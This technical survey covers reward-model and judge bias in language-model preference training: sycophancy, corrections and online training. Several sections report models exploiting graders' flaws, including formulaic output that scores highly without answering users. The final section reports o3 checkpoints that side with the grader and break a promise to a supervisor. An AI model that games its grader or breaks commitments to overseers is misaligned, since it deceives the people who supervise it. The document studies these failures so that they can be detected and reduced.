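A human audit compares a sample of the machine's labels with people's judgements. It is the most direct way to estimate $b$, provided it records the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. But small audits miss moderate biases. *Who Judges Matters* kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. An agreement rate based on those 266 pairs has a margin of error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the 6.7-point average family preference that the study found. People also have biases, including the preference for agreement that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

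Testing the trained model revealed the problem in the Olmo 3 data, but reading individual pairs probably would not have. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a user's factual correction, and none of those showed the model giving in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that removing the 60,000 pairs most associated with sycophancy, according to the model's internal activations, did not reduce it. The paper recommends generating the preferred and rejected responses with models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by letting a judge select from a large pool of models.

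Several judges help to the extent that their errors differ. If $k$ judges have reward errors of equal size and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, averaging their rewards multiplies $b$ by

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

Using four judges halves the bias if their errors are unrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding judges is likely to reduce family preference because each judge favours different models. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Adding judges is less likely to reduce bias from emotional tone, because in Lukassen and colleagues' tests the prompts that misled typed decision models also misled the 2026 language-model judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups.

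If people know which bias they are dealing with, they can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It deducts

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the example where agreement scored 0.5 higher, the deduction is 0.5 and the rate of agreement stays at the reference policy's 30%. The correction does not make the policy less sycophantic than it was to begin with. It also needs a detector that recognizes false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test the correction in training.

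*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models built on a rubric, a list of qualities used to score each response. If sycophancy is on the list, developers can see how much it contributes to the reward and change its weight. If a bias depends on something the rubric leaves out, the reward model has less opportunity to learn it. Biases inside an ordinary reward model are harder to isolate. *One Bias After Another* tested removing an internal direction associated with agreement. This cut one reward model's sycophancy rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on another set.

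Another approach gives suspicious labels less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model for the probability $D$ that a preference reflects a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They then multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by

$$w=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ sets the threshold and $k$ the sharpness of the change. In their simulated data, the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one, and models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

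When biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer wins only if each of its comparisons gets more than three times the weight of a biased one. At $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a detector that gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produces a weight ratio of about 20. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the ratio is 1.6 and the biased answer still wins. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find and correct cases where the detector gave reversed results, so the method needs some trusted labels and a list of the biases to look for.

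Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
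| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so checking only length and that test would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

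Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true reward. In their proof, the same correction gives identical audit results with four different reference policies, yet it succeeds with some and fails with others. They recommend sampling from policies optimized against the corrected reward, using at least two reference models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. Testing a chatbot this way requires only new text and someone to judge it, but a robot policy has to be run in a simulator or on a real machine.

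## Online training that starts from a conservative policy

Developers who sample new responses to audit a policy can also train on them. In the three-response example, the reward model scored C at 2.0 because no comparison contained it. Once the policy generates C and the labeller compares it with B, evidence replaces that guess. If the labeller rates C at 0, C loses to B about 73% of the time, and its score soon falls below B's. But if the labeller favours long answers and C is the longest, it may also rate C at 2.0. C then wins about 73% of the new comparisons, and the new labels reinforce the error. In both cases, new comparisons of A with B still favour B 60% of the time.

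Fresh labels also let online training find and reinforce new mistakes by the labeller, whereas a fixed dataset contains only mistakes about its own responses. During online training, responses with high marks become more common, so a kind of answer that the labeller overrates can grow from one in a thousand to most of the output.

Many papers also use "online" for fixed-label training, in which the policy can exploit the old reward model's errors as well as the labeller's.

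### Robots that keep practising

In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues trained robots offline and then online for a million steps. They compared implicit Q-learning with conservative Q-learning and AWAC, an earlier method designed for this kind of fine-tuning. The table gives total scores before and after the online training.

| Tasks (number of datasets) | AWAC | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
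|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (6) | 107.7 → 108.3 | 151.5 → 231.1 | 370.1 → 473.7 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 46.7 → 103.1 | 31.5 → 9.9 | 38.1 → 124.0 |

Implicit Q-learning improved on all nine datasets. Conservative Q-learning was less predictable. It reached 99.4 on both small mazes, ahead of implicit Q-learning, but fell from 23.0 to 0 on one medium maze. Its starting total for AntMaze was only half its total in the purely offline comparison, which explains part of its deficit against implicit Q-learning.

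In these tests, the simulator gave the true reward for every new attempt. If the reward came instead from a model fitted to old labels, the robot would still learn from practice where its actions lead, but practice would not correct the model's mistakes about which outcomes are good.

### Fresh labels for language models

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used fresh labels to train a language model. At each step, the policy generated two responses to a prompt, a larger language model chose between them, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The researchers ran the labeller on each pair in both orders and averaged its scores to cancel position bias.

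The offline version used human preferences collected in advance. On Reddit summaries, its win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Human raters preferred the online version's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline version's in 8%, with the rest tied. The online version also won on helpfulness, by 59% to 20%, and on harmlessness, by 60% to 4%.

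This comparison changed the labeller as well as the timing of the labels. When Guo and colleagues varied the labeller's size, the online version's win rate against the offline one, as judged by Gemini Pro, was 82% with the large labeller, 47% with a smaller one and 36% with one the same size as the policy. Fresh labels alone did not guarantee an improvement, and much of the gain depended on the labeller.

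Another of their tests is more informative about extrapolation error. They kept the online procedure but replaced the large labeller with a reward model trained on that labeller's earlier judgements. This policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on fresh labels. Some of the difference may come from the reward model's errors on new text, and some from its being a weaker judge in general.

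The policy also closely followed changes in the labeller's instructions. When the prompt asked the labeller to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the policy's average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5. An unintended preference could presumably influence the policy just as easily. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the labeller's choices with numerical scores, which agreed better with human judgements and produced better policies, although more detailed scores also transmit more detail about the labeller's bias.

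### Newer comparisons

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the reward model fixed and varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, DPO on responses from the starting model raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%. Updating the response-generating model every ten steps gave 81.6%, close to the 83.1% from updating it at every step.

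The policy's responses grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues partly controlled for this by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward, and the benchmark also adjusts for length. But accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Adding training problems whose answers a program could check raised accuracy to 57.3% and kept the chat gains. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report mathematics scores for the offline chat model, so it is unclear whether offline training would have harmed accuracy less.

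In Zhang, Basirat and Elliott's *CroCo* (2026), online training did not improve on offline DPO. For the offline data, the model itself wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Using responses from other models reduced the benefit. Online training may therefore help partly by training the policy on text like its own, which a fixed dataset can also supply.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that policies can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large model's verdicts as the truth, trained smaller judges to reproduce them, then trained policies against those judges. When the judges scored immediately, the policy's training score rose but its score from the large model eventually fell. When the judges reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. But these policies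 had learned to produce formulaic output that did not answer the user and still scored highly with both the large model and a different judge used by a public benchmark.

Once trained, the two kinds of judge agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed test set, so that test did little to predict how differently they would behave as training targets. A KL penalty did not improve the results either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before using them in training.

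### The claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that has stayed close to its data is a riskier starting point for online training. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO, setting $\beta$ to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy further on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. These reward models had also been trained on UltraFeedback and never changed, so this was fixed-label training. They used the share of correct final answers as the true reward.

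The main measure compares how the two rewards change from their starting values:

$$G(t)=\frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon}-\frac{r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|r_{\text{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon}.$$

$\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reported damage is the area under $G$ over training, counting only where $G$ is positive.

| $\beta$ | Reported damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
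|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with $\beta$ across the three values tested, but three numbers in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The paper calls the trend statistically significant but does not estimate how much the results vary between runs. Its fitted curve, which puts the best $\beta$ at 1.082, has three adjustable constants and three data points, so it would fit almost any rising set of results exactly, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

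The online penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint is also proportional to $\beta$. If the policies move equally far, the penalty is nearly eight times as large for the most conservative one as for the least conservative one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a conservative starting policy from that of a stronger online penalty.

The damage measure, $G$, has a more serious problem. It was negative most of the time, which means accuracy grew more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. The paper draws the opposite conclusion, that the reward models overestimated performance. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, $G$ fell to about −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so most likely the recorded starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided later accuracies by $\varepsilon$, about 0.00000012. A value of −3 million would then correspond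 to an accuracy of about 36%.

If so, accuracy in that run rose from zero to over a third at some point, and the damage measure didn't count the improvement. It could show damage only when accuracy had returned to zero. A model of this size should solve many school problems, so a starting score of zero probably comes from a small sample or answers in an unexpected format. The paper doesn't report the accuracies, which would settle the question.

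Dividing by the starting reward can mislead even when that reward is not close to zero, because adding a constant to every score fits the preference labels equally well but changes the normalized value. If the average learned reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0, its normalized value doubles. With 5 added to every score, the same improvement is from 5.5 to 6.0, a rise of only 9%.

### The proposed mechanism

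Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and so pushes them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. Their measurements give this little support. Entropy, the measure of variety, was between about 0.81 and 0.82 for all three checkpoints. During online training, it rose slightly in the most conservative policy and fell slightly in the least conservative one. Responses from the high-$\beta$ policy were also closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models' scores for them differed somewhat more.

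The paper also states in its proposition that entropy cannot rise as $\beta$ increases, but concludes in the appendix proof that entropy cannot fall. The proof leaves out a term for the reference policy, so its conclusion holds in general only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability. In the example where A and B start at 50% each, a weak penalty moves the policy towards B and lowers entropy, so increasing $\beta$ raises entropy. But if the reference policy gives A 90% and B 10%, and B's learned reward is higher by 2.2, then $\beta=1$ gives A and B about equal probability. A larger $\beta$ would lower entropy by keeping the policy closer to 90% and 10%.

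The three checkpoints had almost the same entropy, so the difference in the online penalty is at least as plausible an explanation for the results. A stronger penalty could have kept the high-$\beta$ policy from improving its accuracy, which would leave more of its gap positive. A cautious start may still make later reward hacking worse, but this experiment is not good evidence that it does.

### What a sound replication would need

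A replication should vary offline $\beta$ and the online penalty separately, so that each offline checkpoint is trained under the same set of online conditions. Sahoo and colleagues recommend at least three random seeds and five to eight values of $\beta$ spanning a hundredfold range. The comparison should also include the original model without DPO, since differences already present there can't come from conservative training.

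A replication should report accuracy and learned reward separately, in their original units, at several distances from the original model. Damage could then be defined as the fall in accuracy from its peak, which does not depend on an arbitrary constant. The online phase in the original experiment drew its prompts from GSM8K's test set, so a replication should train on other problems. It should also check that the program recognizes correct answers in different formats.

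DPO's $\beta$ is also only one form of conservatism, so testing $\chi$PO, which has a stronger penalty, would show whether any harm comes from conservatism in general or from DPO. Half the runs could receive fresh labels from a judge with a known bias, while the other half used a reward model fitted to that judge's old labels. This would separate extrapolation error from label bias, because fresh labels should reduce the damage from extrapolation but leave the judge's bias in place.

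### Following the grader

A policy can exploit a grader's mistakes without representing the grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more specifically whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. They studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

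Each test used two copies of a checkpoint, fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted that style to help users, on the assumption that they shared the preference. That explanation fails if each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader.

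On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. When the documents described a conflict between users and the developer instead, the results changed little over the run, so the trend was specific to the grader. The increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main tests.

The method also affected honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

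| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have given a reassuring result. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also found a much larger preference for the grader in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests than in the original model.

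They do not report the same test on a model trained fully offline on preferences. The closest case is a check of their method, in which they trained models to imitate fixed examples of pleasing a grader, users or the developer. The test identified the intended target in most cases. Training on fixed data can therefore instil such a preference when the examples display it, but the check doesn't show whether ordinary preference pairs would.

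Fully offline training never scores a policy's own outputs, so the policy may have less opportunity to learn that guessing the grader's preferences is rewarded. But the preferred responses in a dataset may themselves come from models that learned to please graders. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same labeller, some on a fixed set of preference pairs and others online, and then apply the contrasting documents to both groups.
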